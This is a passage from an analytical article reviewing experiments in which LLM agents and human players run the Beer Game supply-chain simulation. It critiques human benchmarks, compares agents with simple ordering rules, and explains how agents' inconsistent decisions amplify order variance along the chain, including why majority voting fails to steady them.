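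People also benefit from better information. In a second experiment with 44 other students, Croson and Donohue gave every player a chart of the stock and backorders at all four stages. The variance of orders fell by 52% at the distributor and 37% at the factory, but by less than 10% at the retailer and wholesaler. This suggests that students with the same help as the agents would have set a harder benchmark, although the agents did not receive the same information as these students, and lower variance does not directly mean lower cost. A budget cap might also have prevented the two results that Long and colleagues dropped.

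Croson and Donohue's experiments had other features of a careful human benchmark. The researchers reported which course their players came from and how far they were into their degrees. They assigned players to positions at random and used a computer to keep the accounts. Every team faced the same sequence of customer orders, so differences between teams could not come from demand. The players did not know that the game would last 48 weeks.

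They also paid for performance. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of

bonus = $20 × (highest cost − own team's cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost)

The team with the lowest costs earned $20 per person, the team with the highest costs earned nothing, and a team halfway between them earned $10 per person. A team that had fallen behind could therefore still earn more by controlling its costs. In Sterman's games, the winners took the whole pot, so a team with no hope of winning had no financial reason to keep its costs down.

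Researchers comparing people with agents should also decide before anyone plays which results they will discard, and apply the same rule to both sides. Long and colleagues dropped human results that looked anomalous. Their cost table also has no results for Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, the two models that often broke the ordering rules, so it leaves out failures that a firm using either model would have had to pay for.

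### A test that people won

*AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans* reports a June 2026 experiment with only four teams of agents and two teams of people. Over 32 weeks, the agents' costs averaged 4,709 and the people's 1,814, a ratio of 2.6. A simulated chain in which every stage passed on the orders it received cost 1,472, less than either average.

The people's orders grew less along the chain than the agents' did. Their highest weekly order averaged 9 cases at the retailer and 18 at the factory, compared with 16 and 59 for the agents. The agents' costs were concentrated in the middle of the chain, at the wholesaler and distributor.

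Claude Opus 4.8 designed and ran this experiment, but 16 sub-agents running on an unnamed smaller, faster model placed the orders. The experiment is therefore not evidence of how well Opus 4.8 would play. The sub-agents had a simple prompt and did not remember their strategy from week to week. Each saw its own stock, the incoming order and the incoming shipment, which is not enough to work out how much beer is still on its way. The sub-agents had not read the simulation's source code, although the company argues that the agents had more context than the people because Opus had read it.

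Some of the people had played before, and there was only one session. Even if all four agent teams finished behind both human teams, chance alone would produce that order one time in 15. The company, happily.ai, sells software that measures how information moves between employees, and it ends its account by telling potential customers that their people coordinate better than their agents. To its credit, it lists most of the experiment's weaknesses itself.

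The human results are more informative than the agents'. In this game a case in stock cost 1 a week and a backorder cost 2, twice the charges in the Georgia Tech game. At those lower charges, the two human teams would have had costs of 782 and 1,032 over 32 weeks. The best Georgia Tech team had costs of 1,582.50 over only 25 weeks, and the Qwen agents without help averaged 1,585. The two games may differ in their delays, and two teams are a very small sample. But if Long and colleagues had used these players as their benchmark, all three of the models they tested without help over 25 weeks would have had higher costs than the human teams.

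### The missing player

Human results vary so much from group to group that an agent's percentage saving against people means little without a fixed point of reference. A conventional ordering algorithm can provide one, because it follows the same rules every time and any researcher can run it. It is also a more relevant comparison for many firms. Inventory-tracking systems already came with automated ordering software when Croson and Donohue wrote in 2006, so the alternative to an agent at these firms is a program rather than a student. Long and colleagues do not compare their agents with such a program.

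The simplest candidate is steady ordering, in which each stage passes on the order it receives, as it would under the order-up-to rule with a fixed target. Croson and Donohue cite a proof that this kind of policy is optimal for a chain with fixed delays when everyone knows the distribution of demand and that distribution does not change. In the classical game demand jumps once, so steady ordering is not the best possible play there, but it is still a useful yardstick.

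In the standard beer game that Croson and Donohue describe, each stage starts with 12 cases. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two weeks to come back. The factory needs three weeks to brew. When customers start buying eight cases a week in week 5, the retailer immediately orders eight but receives only four a week through week 8. Over those four weeks it falls short by 16 cases and has 12 in stock, so it ends up owing its customers four.

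The wholesaler has the same problem two weeks later, and the distributor two weeks after that. Each short delivery adds four cases to the backorders of every stage below it. From week 16 on, the retailer owes 12 cases, the wholesaler eight and the distributor four. Nobody orders extra to catch up, so the chain pays 24 a week until the game ends.

With the usual charges, the calculated cost is 408 over 20 weeks, 37% less than the best agents' 652 and 41% less than the best student team's total. Over 25 weeks it is 528, a third of the Qwen agents' 1,585. Over 32 weeks it is 696. The simulated chain in happily.ai's experiment cost 736 at the same prices, so the calculation is at least close to what a working version of the game produces.

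The exact delays in the Georgia Tech game are unclear, and its starting stock may have been different. With the shorter delays in the agents' prompt, steady ordering costs even less, at 156, as in the earlier example. Under either set of delays, steady ordering, which fits in one line of code, would have beaten every agent set-up in the 20-week comparison. Long and colleagues could check this in minutes by running the rule in their simulator.

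A tuned rule can probably achieve even lower costs than the best agents. Sterman's rule, which he tuned on the game itself, had a tenth of his teams' costs, while the best agents had a fifth of the Georgia Tech students' costs.

Controlling all four stages is an easy test for these rules. *Results of a Beer Game Experiment: Should a Manager Always Behave According to the Book?*, by Edali and Yasarcan, starts from the known result that the best settings for managing a single stock also suit a whole supply chain. The question in the title matters because a firm that follows the textbook rule may have suppliers and customers who do not. A thorough test would therefore run the rule in every position and also in one position at a time, with agents or people in the other three. If agents cope better than a fixed rule with erratic partners, the difference should appear in the one-position runs.

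A program trained by reinforcement learning would be a tougher opponent. It tries out many orders in simulation and shifts towards those that lead to lower costs, without needing a language model. Long and colleagues cite several studies that train programs this way to manage inventory, but they do not include one in their comparison, so we can't tell whether a language model contributes anything that a much smaller program could not learn. The language model also needs far more computing. In happily.ai's experiment, the agents used about 13.6 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to place 592 orders, or roughly 23,000 tokens per order.

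## Whether agents make the same ordering errors as people

A firm that lets an agent place its orders wants low costs. A researcher who uses an agent instead of a student in an experiment wants it to order as the student would, mistakes included. An agent that does one of these jobs well may not do the other well. The steady-ordering rule from the previous section would be a cheap replacement for a human planner, but it would be useless for simulating one because people don't order that way. An agent that imitated the Georgia Tech students perfectly would sometimes lose control of its costs, as four of their eleven teams did.

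Croson and Donohue's version of the Beer Game is a good test of whether agents imitate human ordering errors. Customers buy between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and all the players know this. Steady ordering is then the best policy and would keep the variance of every stage's orders equal to that of customer demand, about 6.7. In 2023, Davis and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment with new players at two universities, which gave later researchers more human results for comparison.

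### The same symptoms

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had agents play a 20-week game with the same demand. They used two models that answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Some chains used a single model, while others had one reasoning model and three that answer directly. They ran each set-up 32 times.

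The researchers tested for the bullwhip effect with a sign test, which counts how often a stage's orders vary more than those of the stage it supplies. Without the effect, this should happen about half the time. Each run has three steps up the chain, so 32 runs give 96 comparisons. Orders grew more variable in so many of them that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 times (p < 0.001).

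Jiang and colleagues report that variance rose by 74% to 82% in chains that ran on one model, but they don't say clearly whether this is for one step or the whole chain. If it is for one step, variance would grow five- or sixfold over three steps, similar to the 5.4-fold growth among Croson and Donohue's students. If it is for the whole chain, the agents amplified orders less than the logistics professionals did.

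The agents also seemed to neglect beer already on order. Jiang and colleagues estimated how a stage's order changes with each extra case in stock and each extra case on order. A player who fully accounts for both should respond equally to each. In every set-up, the agents responded less to beer on order than to stock, as all 44 of Croson and Donohue's students had. But the published results include only significance levels, so we can't tell whether the agents' neglect was as severe as that of Sterman's players.

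Jiang and colleagues call this a human-like bias, but their control experiments weaken that interpretation. They trained two programs by reinforcement learning, without any human text, and both also amplified orders and neglected the pipeline. A simple rule that tracks recent demand showed neither problem to a significant degree. The agents' errors may therefore come from the difficulty of ordering with delays rather than from anything the models learned about people.

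The agents may also have had less information than the students. The prompts that Jiang and colleagues print do not mention how customer demand is distributed. An agent that doesn't know this has a sensible reason to look for trends in the orders it receives. Croson and Donohue's design was meant to exclude that explanation.

### Similar medians, very different averages

Jiang and colleagues compare the variance of their agents' orders with the human results from Davis and colleagues. The table shows chains in which all four agents used the same model. "Sharing" means every stage could see the stock and backorders of the whole chain.

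| Players | Mean variance, no sharing | Median, no sharing | Median, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 8,434 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 1,148 | 30.9 | 19.8 |

They conclude that agents are much steadier than people. On average, people's orders were roughly 20 to 290 times as variable. But the medians are close, and GPT-4.1's is higher than that of the people in Dallas. Almost all of the difference in the means comes from a few people who placed wildly erratic orders. In Madison, the mean rose from 1,148 to 4,647 with sharing, while the median fell by a third.

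The length of the game may matter too. Jiang and colleagues describe 20 weeks as consistent with earlier studies, but Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, rebuilt the same human experiment over 48 weeks. If the people played for 48 weeks, their orders had more than twice as long to escalate.

The reasoning models had lower costs than the ordinary models but resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1's chains cost 487 on average, compared with 751 for DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5's cost 567, compared with 642 for GPT-4.1. Because the two DeepSeek models share an architecture, comparing them gives better evidence that reasoning lowers costs than the comparisons by Long and colleagues do, although the models' training still differed. Both reasoning models had median variances well below those of either group of people, while the ordinary models were closer to the human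 medians.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, included the conventional ordering rules that Long and colleagues left out. They compared DeepSeek-R1's costs over 12 weeks with those of an order-up-to rule and a demand-tracking rule. The model had lower costs than both rules in four of five demand patterns, and the order-up-to rule had the lowest costs when demand was seasonal. The order-up-to rule would have been a stronger benchmark with a better-chosen target, because its target was the stage's production capacity, at least 20 cases, even when customers bought only four a week. Comparing the model's costs with those of ordering rules can't show whether it orders like a person.

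### Does shared information help agents as it helps people?

In the runs by Jiang and colleagues, sharing stock figures reduced order variance with all four models. But the instructions also changed. Agents without shared figures were told to decide solely from their own local state, while agents with shared figures were asked to make globally optimal decisions. Either the information or the instructions could have reduced the variance.

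The agents' instructions also weaken the claim that they are self-interested. When Jiang and colleagues put one reasoning model at the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that stage's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. They interpret this as selfishness, which disappears with sharing. But their experiment told each agent to minimise its own stage's costs, so an agent that does this isn't showing a bias. Croson and Donohue, by contrast, paid players according to their team's costs.

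Zhang and colleagues, however, ran the game with 11 models, all older or without a reasoning phase, and found that sharing information made orders significantly steadier only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. One passage in the appendix adds Llama 3.3 70B, but that model's results for individual stages contradict this. DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant effect, although it had shown a clear one in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. The two experiments differed in their prompts, their length and the figures that agents shared.

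The nine failures are weak evidence that models differ from people, because three groups of people would also have failed by the same standard. Zhang and colleagues count an effect as reproduced only if its p-value is below 0.01. Jiang and colleagues report that the same kind of test gives p-values of 0.028 for Croson and Donohue's students, 0.221 for the players in Dallas, and 0.048 for the players in Madison.

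The results for individual stages are better evidence that agents and people differ. Among Croson and Donohue's students, sharing information mainly steadied orders at the distributor and factory. With GPT-4, it steadied orders at the retailer and wholesaler but made them more erratic at the distributor and factory. With Llama 3.1 8B and the smallest Qwen model, the results suggest that sharing information made orders less steady at every stage.

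Firms rarely share data with a whole supply chain, so *LLM based agents in supply chain games*, from the same research group as the work of Jiang and colleagues, tested sharing between two neighbouring stages. The group reports benefits comparable to those of full sharing but gives no effect sizes. The choice of model also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the steadiest orders under every sharing arrangement, Llama 3.1 8B was generally the least steady, and Qwen 2.5 32B was in between. Replacing two of four Llama agents with stronger ones that shared information brought the chain's variance close to that of an all-Qwen chain. Researchers who use agents to imitate people can therefore get different results depending on the model they choose.

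### Giving agents an attitude to risk

Changing the prompt can affect agents' behaviour at least as much as changing the model. Wang and colleagues compared cautious agents that ordered extra stock, neutral agents, and risk-seeking agents that kept stock low and accepted shortages. In their sharing condition, each stage could see its supplier's stock, backorders and lead times. The table gives order variance as a multiple, apparently of customer demand variance.

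| Agents | Retailer, no sharing | Retailer, sharing | Factory, no sharing | Factory, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 6.1 | 4.8 | 54,216 | 378 |
| Neutral | 0.9 | 0.8 | 109 | 6.3 |
| Risk-seeking | 1.5 | 2.4 | 246 | 112 |

Sharing information made risk-seeking retailers 63% more variable and wholesalers 51% more variable, made almost no difference to distributors, and cut the factory's variance by 54%. Wang and colleagues suggest that risk-seeking agents overreact to the extra information. For instance, a retailer with little stock might place a large order as soon as it sees its wholesaler running low.

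This finding is tentative because Wang and colleagues report only one figure per stage, with no measure of spread. They also write elsewhere in the paper that sharing reduced the bullwhip effect at every stage, which their figures contradict. The largest figure is strange because, if it is a multiple of the variance of customer demand, the factory's weekly orders had a standard deviation of about 600 cases, although it could produce only 20 a week.

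The exact figures may be unreliable, but changing the agents' attitude to risk changed the factory's variance about 500-fold. A researcher could probably choose a risk attitude that makes the agents behave like almost any group of people, so a match would not show that the model had predicted those people's behaviour.

### The right direction but too little variety

Zhang and colleagues repeated nine published experiments with agents, including the Beer Game. The others cover auctions, forecasts, queues, contracts and similar decisions. The researchers gave the models instructions adapted from those for the human participants, then ran the original statistical tests on the answers. According to their results table, models reproduced the human finding in 54 of 99 combinations of model and experiment. The models did so in 37 of 55 combinations when one participant decided alone, but in only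 2 of 22 when four participants interacted, as in the Beer Game.

A model can err in the same direction as people without matching the spread of their orders. In one experiment, participants order stock once for each selling period and lose whatever they don't sell. For a high-profit product, the best order is 225 units, and people typically order too little. Llama 3.3 70B also ordered too little, averaging 164 units, but it kept choosing the same few numbers, while people's orders varied widely.

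Zhang and colleagues measured such differences with the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of human answers. In the Beer Game without sharing, the distance ranged from 5.5 to 23.4, presumably in cases, while customers buy only four cases a week on average. These figures are uncertain, since Llama 3.3 70B has a distance of 8.3 in one table and about 3.9 in another. For this model, a mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance.

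Researchers can make a model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. In the Beer Game with sharing, raising the temperature reduced the distance for Qwen 2.5 32B from 9.2 to 6.1, but the highest setting increased it to 135. Random variation is a poor substitute for the differences between people, which can last a whole game, as they did between Sterman's two factories.

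Zhang and colleagues also had a second model grade the reasons that Llama 3.3 70B gave for its decisions. In many of the experiments, the more strongly Llama argued for repeating its previous choice, the further its results were from those of people, who kept adjusting their choices. In the Beer Game, repeating previous orders makes an agent a poor imitation of a person, but it could also let the agent run the supply chain at a lower cost than a person would.

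### Steady orders can still be costly

Order variance measures how much orders swing, but not whether they are the right size. Suppose customers always buy four cases a week. If a stage orders four cases every week in one run and five in another, both runs have an order variance of zero. But once the extra cases start to arrive, the stage's stock in the second run grows by one case a week, which adds 105 to its holding costs over 20 weeks.

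The agents' orders were also steadier in some runs than in others. With GPT-4.1 and no sharing, order variance had a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 90. The standard deviation was larger than the mean in seven of the eight combinations of model and sharing that Jiang and colleagues compared with people. They don't make clear whether they combined the four stages of each run, so some of this spread may reflect differences between stages. People's results varied even more, but they came from many different players. By contrast, the costs of Long and colleagues' Qwen runs varied widely with a single model and prompt.

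## Why identical runs end differently

Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times with each of three models. Costs differed from run to run, even though the prompts, the starting stock and the customers' purchases were the same every time.

| Model | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run | Worst run ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 | 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 | 2.2 |
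| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 | 1.8 |

The Qwen agents were the steadiest of the three, but their worst run cost about three standard deviations more than their average. If their costs followed a bell curve, only about 3% of 30-run experiments would include a run that expensive. Their costs are therefore probably lopsided, with many similar runs and a few expensive ones.

Much of the spread in total costs seems to arise late in the game. In the 20-week game, the standard deviation was 906 for GPT-5 mini and 956 for Llama 4 Maverick. In the 25-week game, it was about 1,770 and 2,090, calculated from the percentages in the table. If weekly costs had varied equally throughout, making the game a quarter longer would normally have increased the spread by no more than about a quarter, but it roughly doubled. Unless the two games had different settings, the runs diverged much faster in the last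 five weeks than before.

A low average cost and a narrow spread do not always go together. Across identical 20-week runs, Long and colleagues report coefficients of variation, which measure spread relative to the average, from 13% to 46%. GPT-4o mini had the 13%, but its agents ran up more than twice the students' costs.

### Two ways for differences to grow

To define agent bullwhip, Long and colleagues take one stage in one week and compare its orders across all the runs. Let σ²(k,t) be the variance of those orders for stage k in week t, where the retailer is stage 1 and the factory is stage 4. They then form two ratios:

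$$\Psi_k(t) = \frac{\sigma^2_{k,t}}{\sigma^2_{k-1,t}}, \qquad \Phi_k(t) = \frac{\sigma^2_{k,t+1}}{\sigma^2_{k,t}}$$

The ratio Ψ compares a stage with the stage it supplies in the same week, and the ratio Φ compares a stage with itself one week later. Agent bullwhip occurs when Ψ is above 1, which means differences grow upstream, or when Φ is above 1, which means they grow over time.

Suppose that in week 10 of three runs, the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 5, 8 and 11. The variance across runs is 1 for the retailer and 9 for the wholesaler, so the wholesaler's Ψ is 9/1 = 9. If the retailer orders 6, 8 and 10 cases in week 11, its variance rises from 1 to 4, so its Φ is 4/1 = 4. The retailer has no Ψ because customers buy the same amount in every run, so the ratio would divide by zero.

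The ordinary bullwhip effect can be severe even when there is no agent bullwhip. In the first section's worked example, the factory ended up brewing 68 cases. A program following the same rule would brew 68 cases in that week of every run, so the variance between runs would be zero.

With the Qwen agents, differences between the 30 runs grew both up the supply chain and over time. In week 15, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also moved further apart over the weeks. The Qwen agents were the steadiest in the table, so the pattern may well be stronger with the other two models.

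Long and colleagues say this contradicts a common intuition that agents become more reliable as they make more decisions and see the results. The agents received feedback on their costs, but feedback in a prompt doesn't change the underlying model. They also faced more varied situations as the runs diverged, so there was little reason to expect their orders to converge.

### What one unusual order does

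A small example shows how a single odd decision spreads. Suppose customers buy eight cases of beer a week and every stage steadily orders eight. Each stage keeps one spare case in stock. Orders arrive after two weeks if the supplier has enough beer. Each stage moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards the newest order it receives, and aims for an inventory position of three times its forecast, plus the spare case.

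In week 10, the retailer orders ten cases instead of eight for no good reason. Everyone then follows the rule perfectly. The table shows the resulting orders, rounded to whole cases.

| Week | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 8 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Distributor orders | 8 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
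| Factory brews | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

The wholesaler has nine cases available in week 10, so it ships nine and owes one. The next week it orders two extra cases to replace what the retailer took. It also raises its forecast from 8 to 8.4, which adds 1.2 cases to its target, so it orders about 11. The distributor falls short by about two cases and the factory by about four. The retailer has two more cases on the way than it needs, so it orders only six in week 11. This reduction travels up the chain a week behind the earlier increase, and it grows too.

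By week 13 the factory is brewing twice its usual amount, and in week 14 it brews nothing. The extra beer is ready in week 15, when nobody needs it, and the factory's stock rises to almost ten cases. If the retailer had not made its mistake, every number in the table would be eight.

When agents place the orders, the change in stock and backorders also changes their prompts. In the run without the slip, the wholesaler's agent reads that the retailer wants eight cases and there is no backlog. In the other run, it reads that the retailer wanted ten and one case is overdue. The agent would probably place different orders in the two runs even if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Any further odd decisions would then change the orders again.

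Ordering differs from many other tasks in which people have tested agents for consistency. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 records of agents using software tools, across six models and 19 tasks. When agents repeated a task, they reliably chose the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently, and those differences had almost no connection with success. In the Beer Game, the order quantity is the only detail an agent fills in, and it changes the conditions for every later decision.

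### Does the jump in demand cause the spread?

Customer demand follows the same pattern in every run, including a jump in week 5. Perhaps the jump confuses the agents, so that some treat it as a lasting change while others wait. All 30 runs of each model include the jump, so we can't tell from them whether the agents' orders would also diverge without it.

A test with constant demand could settle this, because there would be nothing to predict. If every stage started in balance and repeated the order it received, its orders would be the same every week and in every run. If the agents' orders still varied, the jump in demand could not be the cause.

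In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) had people play the Beer Game under conditions that removed all the operational causes of the bullwhip effect. Customer demand was constant and every player knew it. Orders still became unstable and grew along the chain, and players still gave too little weight to beer already on order. These swings occurred within single games, so they are only indirect evidence about the spread between agents' runs. Croson and colleagues suggest that one cause is coordination risk: players order extra as protection because they can't be sure that the others will order sensibly.

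Coordination risk could affect agents as well. An agent at the distributor can't tell whether a large order reflects a real shortage or a mistake by the wholesaler's agent, so ordering some extra stock may be reasonable. This would explain why agents order too much, but it would explain differences between identical runs only if the amount of extra stock they ordered also varied from run to run.

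### Splitting the variance

In a real supply chain, customer demand and the agents' decisions would both vary. Long and colleagues separate their effects with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For the order q of a given stage in a given week, it gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid D]\big)}_{\text{demand-driven}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid D)\big]}_{\text{decision-driven}}$$

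where D is the whole sequence of customer purchases. The first term measures how much the average order changes when demand changes. The second measures how much orders still vary when demand is the same.

Suppose customers follow one of two demand patterns, each half the time, and researchers run the game many times with each. In week 12, the factory brews an average of 10 cases under the first pattern, with a variance of 4, and 16 cases under the second, with a variance of 8. Each average is 3 cases from their midpoint of 13, so the demand-driven part of the variance is 3², or 9. The decision-driven part is the average of 4 and 8, which is 6. The total variance is 15.

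The first term is zero in the 30 identical runs because they all had the same demand pattern, so all the differences between them come from decisions. Long and colleagues use the term "decision bullwhip" for the growth of the decision-driven part along the chain.

### A formula for the growth

They then ask how quickly each part grows, using a simplified chain that can be solved exactly. Every stage follows the order-up-to rule, which Long and colleagues say the newer models often used. Its forecast moves a fraction λ of the way towards the newest order it has received. Its target is θ times the forecast, plus a random error ε:

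$$\text{order} = \theta \times \text{forecast} + \varepsilon - \text{inventory position}$$

A common choice for θ is the lead time plus one, so the target covers expected sales until the next order arrives. The error ε represents an agent's inconsistency. For instance, in the same situation, the agent might add two cases of safety stock in one run and none in another.

The simplified chain needs several further assumptions:

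- Orders can be negative, as if a stage could send beer back.
- Lead times are fixed.
- Customer demand in one week is unrelated to demand in any other week.
- The errors average zero and are unrelated across stages, across weeks and to customer demand.

Under these assumptions, each stage multiplies the variance it receives by at least

$$\Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

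on its way up the chain. If stages have different settings, θ and λ are lower limits that hold for all of them. Γ is always greater than 1, and it rises with both settings. A longer lead time usually means a higher θ, and a stage that reacts strongly to the newest order has a high λ.

The previous example, with a θ of 3 and a λ of 0.2, shows where this number comes from. When the retailer ordered two extra cases, the wholesaler ordered 3.2 extra, or 1.6 times as many. Variance depends on squares, and 1.6 squared is 2.56. The wholesaler's forecast then takes several weeks to return to normal, which adds another 0.04. The total is 2.6, which matches the formula.

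Long and colleagues prove two theorems from this. If customer demand has a variance of at least σ²(D), the demand-driven variance at stage k is at least

$$V_k^D \ge \sigma_D^2\,\Gamma^k$$

If the errors at stage j have a variance of at least σ²(j), the decision-driven variance at stage k is at least

$$V_k^{\varepsilon} \ge 2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2\,\Gamma^{\,k-j}$$

The factor of 2 arises because a stage corrects its own errors. In the example, the retailer ordered two cases too many in week 10 and two cases too few in week 11. Each error therefore affects two orders, so the variance of a stage's orders is twice the variance of its errors. The sum arises because every stage adds its own errors to those it receives.

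The table applies both theorems with θ set to 3. Customer demand has a variance of 1, as do the errors at each stage, so a typical error is about one case.

| Stage | Demand-driven, λ = 0.2 | Decision-driven, λ = 0.2 | Demand-driven, λ = 0.05 | Decision-driven, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Wholesaler | 6.8 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Distributor | 17.6 | 20.7 | 2.3 | 8.1 |
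| Factory | 45.7 | 55.9 | 3.1 | 12.8 |

With a λ of 0.2, Γ is 2.6. Errors of about one case at each stage lead to a decision-driven variance of 55.9 at the factory, or a standard deviation of about 7.5 cases. The theorems give only minimum values, but in this example they are fairly close to the exact values. The exact decision-driven part of the factory's variance is about 65, and the other part is about 50.

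With a λ of 0.05, forecasts hardly react to a single order and Γ falls to about 1.3. Both parts of the variance shrink, but the demand-driven part shrinks more, to 3.1, while the decision-driven part is still 12.8, about four times as large. Even if Γ were 1 and no stage amplified variance, the decision-driven part would rise by 2 at each stage because each agent adds new errors. Cautious forecasting therefore reduces the variance caused by changing demand more than the variance caused by agents' inconsistent decisions.

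### What the formula implies

The effect of an agent's inconsistency depends heavily on its position in the supply chain. With a λ of 0.2, the retailer's errors account for 35.2 of the factory's 55.9, while the factory's own errors account for only 2. If all four agents are equally inconsistent and a firm can fix only one, it should fix the retailer, which is closest to the customer.

Some of the Qwen agents may have been more consistent than others, though. The retailer's orders barely varied in week 15, so its agent's errors were probably small. Either the chain amplified small differences very strongly, or the agents further up made larger errors of their own. The retailer has an easier job because it sees customers buy eight cases every week, while the others see another agent's orders, which may swing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting a fixed program in the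 first three positions and an agent only at the factory. If the factory's orders still varied widely between runs, its agent would be responsible.

Long and colleagues argue that familiar remedies for the bullwhip effect, such as information sharing and smoother forecasts, mainly reduce demand-driven variance. Under their formula, however, these remedies could also reduce decision-driven variance, because the same Γ multiplies both. In the table, smoother forecasts cut the factory's decision-driven variance from 55.9 to 12.8.

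Sharing sales figures could reduce the variance further. Suppose every stage based its forecast on customers' purchases, which are the same in every run. Each stage would still pass on differences in the orders it receives, but would no longer enlarge them. The factory's decision-driven variance would then be exactly 8, or 2 from each stage, compared with about 65 when every stage forecasts from the orders it receives, even though the agents would be just as inconsistent as before. Real agents may not use the figures this way, since they may react to both the sales figures and the incoming order.

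### Where the simplified chain departs from the game

The earlier example broke one of the assumptions. Before rounding, the rule gave a factory order of about −2 cases in week 14, which the table shows as zero because a factory can't brew a negative amount. Negative results are common when orders vary widely. If the factory's orders average eight cases with a standard deviation of about eight, the formula produces a negative order in roughly one week out of six.

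The assumption that errors are independent is also strong. All four agents run on the same model, so they may misjudge similar situations in the same way. An agent may also repeat the same error week after week. If a retailer's agent sets its target two cases too high every week of a run, it orders two extra cases in the first week. After that it orders only what customers buy, because its position is already at the higher target. Lasting errors like this add much less variance than the theorem's minimum. The minimum values are therefore guaranteed only for the simplified chain, and a real model's variance could be higher or lower.

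The rule also counts all beer on order, even when the supplier delivers it late, so a shortage has no effect on later orders in the simplified chain. Yet Long and colleagues themselves say that untrained models overreact to backlogs and neglect beer already on order. If so, a shortage would lead an agent to order more, then order more again before the first beer arrived, as Sterman's players did. The formula leaves out this source of growth.

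The omission may explain why differences between runs soon level off in the simplified chain but seem to have kept growing with the real agents. Long and colleagues prove that, with customer demand fixed, the variance between runs at any stage of the simplified chain never falls from one week to the next. With the settings used above, however, the retailer's variance reaches its final value in the second week, and the factory's has practically reached its own by the fifth. The spread of the real agents' costs still increased between 20 and 25 weeks. Agents may become less consistent when they face large backlogs or surpluses, which would make each week's errors larger than the last. The simplified chain can't reproduce this because the size of its errors doesn't depend on the state of the chain.

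### Voting did not help

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different orders. A common way to reduce this randomness is to ask the model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with the Qwen agents, using 10 answers for each order in one set of runs and 100 in another. A single run has 100 decisions, so getting 100 answers for each takes 10,000 answers.

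Orders still varied substantially from run to run, and extreme orders still occurred. Long and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from poor decision policies rather than incidental randomness. They argue that an untrained model has no stable way of managing stock and makes systematic errors, so generating more answers repeats the same faulty reasoning.

A model that consistently applied a faulty policy would place the same faulty orders in every run. One factory in Sterman's games ignored all the beer it had on order, and its stock reached 69 cases. A program with the same habit would do as badly every time. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that consistency and correctness are independent, because an agent can fail consistently. GPT-4o mini came close to this, with high costs and a low coefficient of variation.

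Voting should make a systematic error more consistent. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that as the number of votes grows, the result settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the Qwen model usually ordered too much when it saw a backlog, a vote among 100 answers should have led to almost the same excessive order in every run. Costs would have stayed high but varied less between runs. A poor policy can therefore explain the high costs, but it can't explain the variation on its own.

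### Close votes

Near-ties between answers could help make identical runs end differently. A few votes are enough to pick the more common answer reliably only if it has a clear lead. Suppose a model answers a prompt with either 8 cases or 14 cases, and gives 8 more often. The table shows how often 14 would still win the vote if a coin toss breaks ties.

| Share of answers that are 8 | One answer | Vote among 10 | Vote among 100 |
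|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 10% | less than 0.01% |
| 52% | 48% | 45% | 35% |

When 8 has a clear lead, 100 votes remove practically all the randomness. When the answers are almost tied, 100 votes remove little of it, and about a third of runs still get the larger order. A formula in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows how demanding close cases are. If the most common answer has a share p of more than half, the chance that it fails to win a majority of K votes is at most

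$$e^{-2K(p-\frac{1}{2})^2}$$

At a share of 52%, this guarantees a failure rate below 1% only with about 5,800 or more votes. One close vote early in the game may be enough to send a run off course, because its effects carry through the chain into later weeks.

Majority voting is also poorly suited to order quantities, because it treats 11 and 12 cases as no more alike than 11 and 40. If a model's answers are scattered over a dozen nearby quantities, none may have much of a lead, and the winner can change from one vote to the next. The median would be much steadier in that case, although it wouldn't help if the model were split evenly between 8 and 14.

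### Small differences that survive the vote

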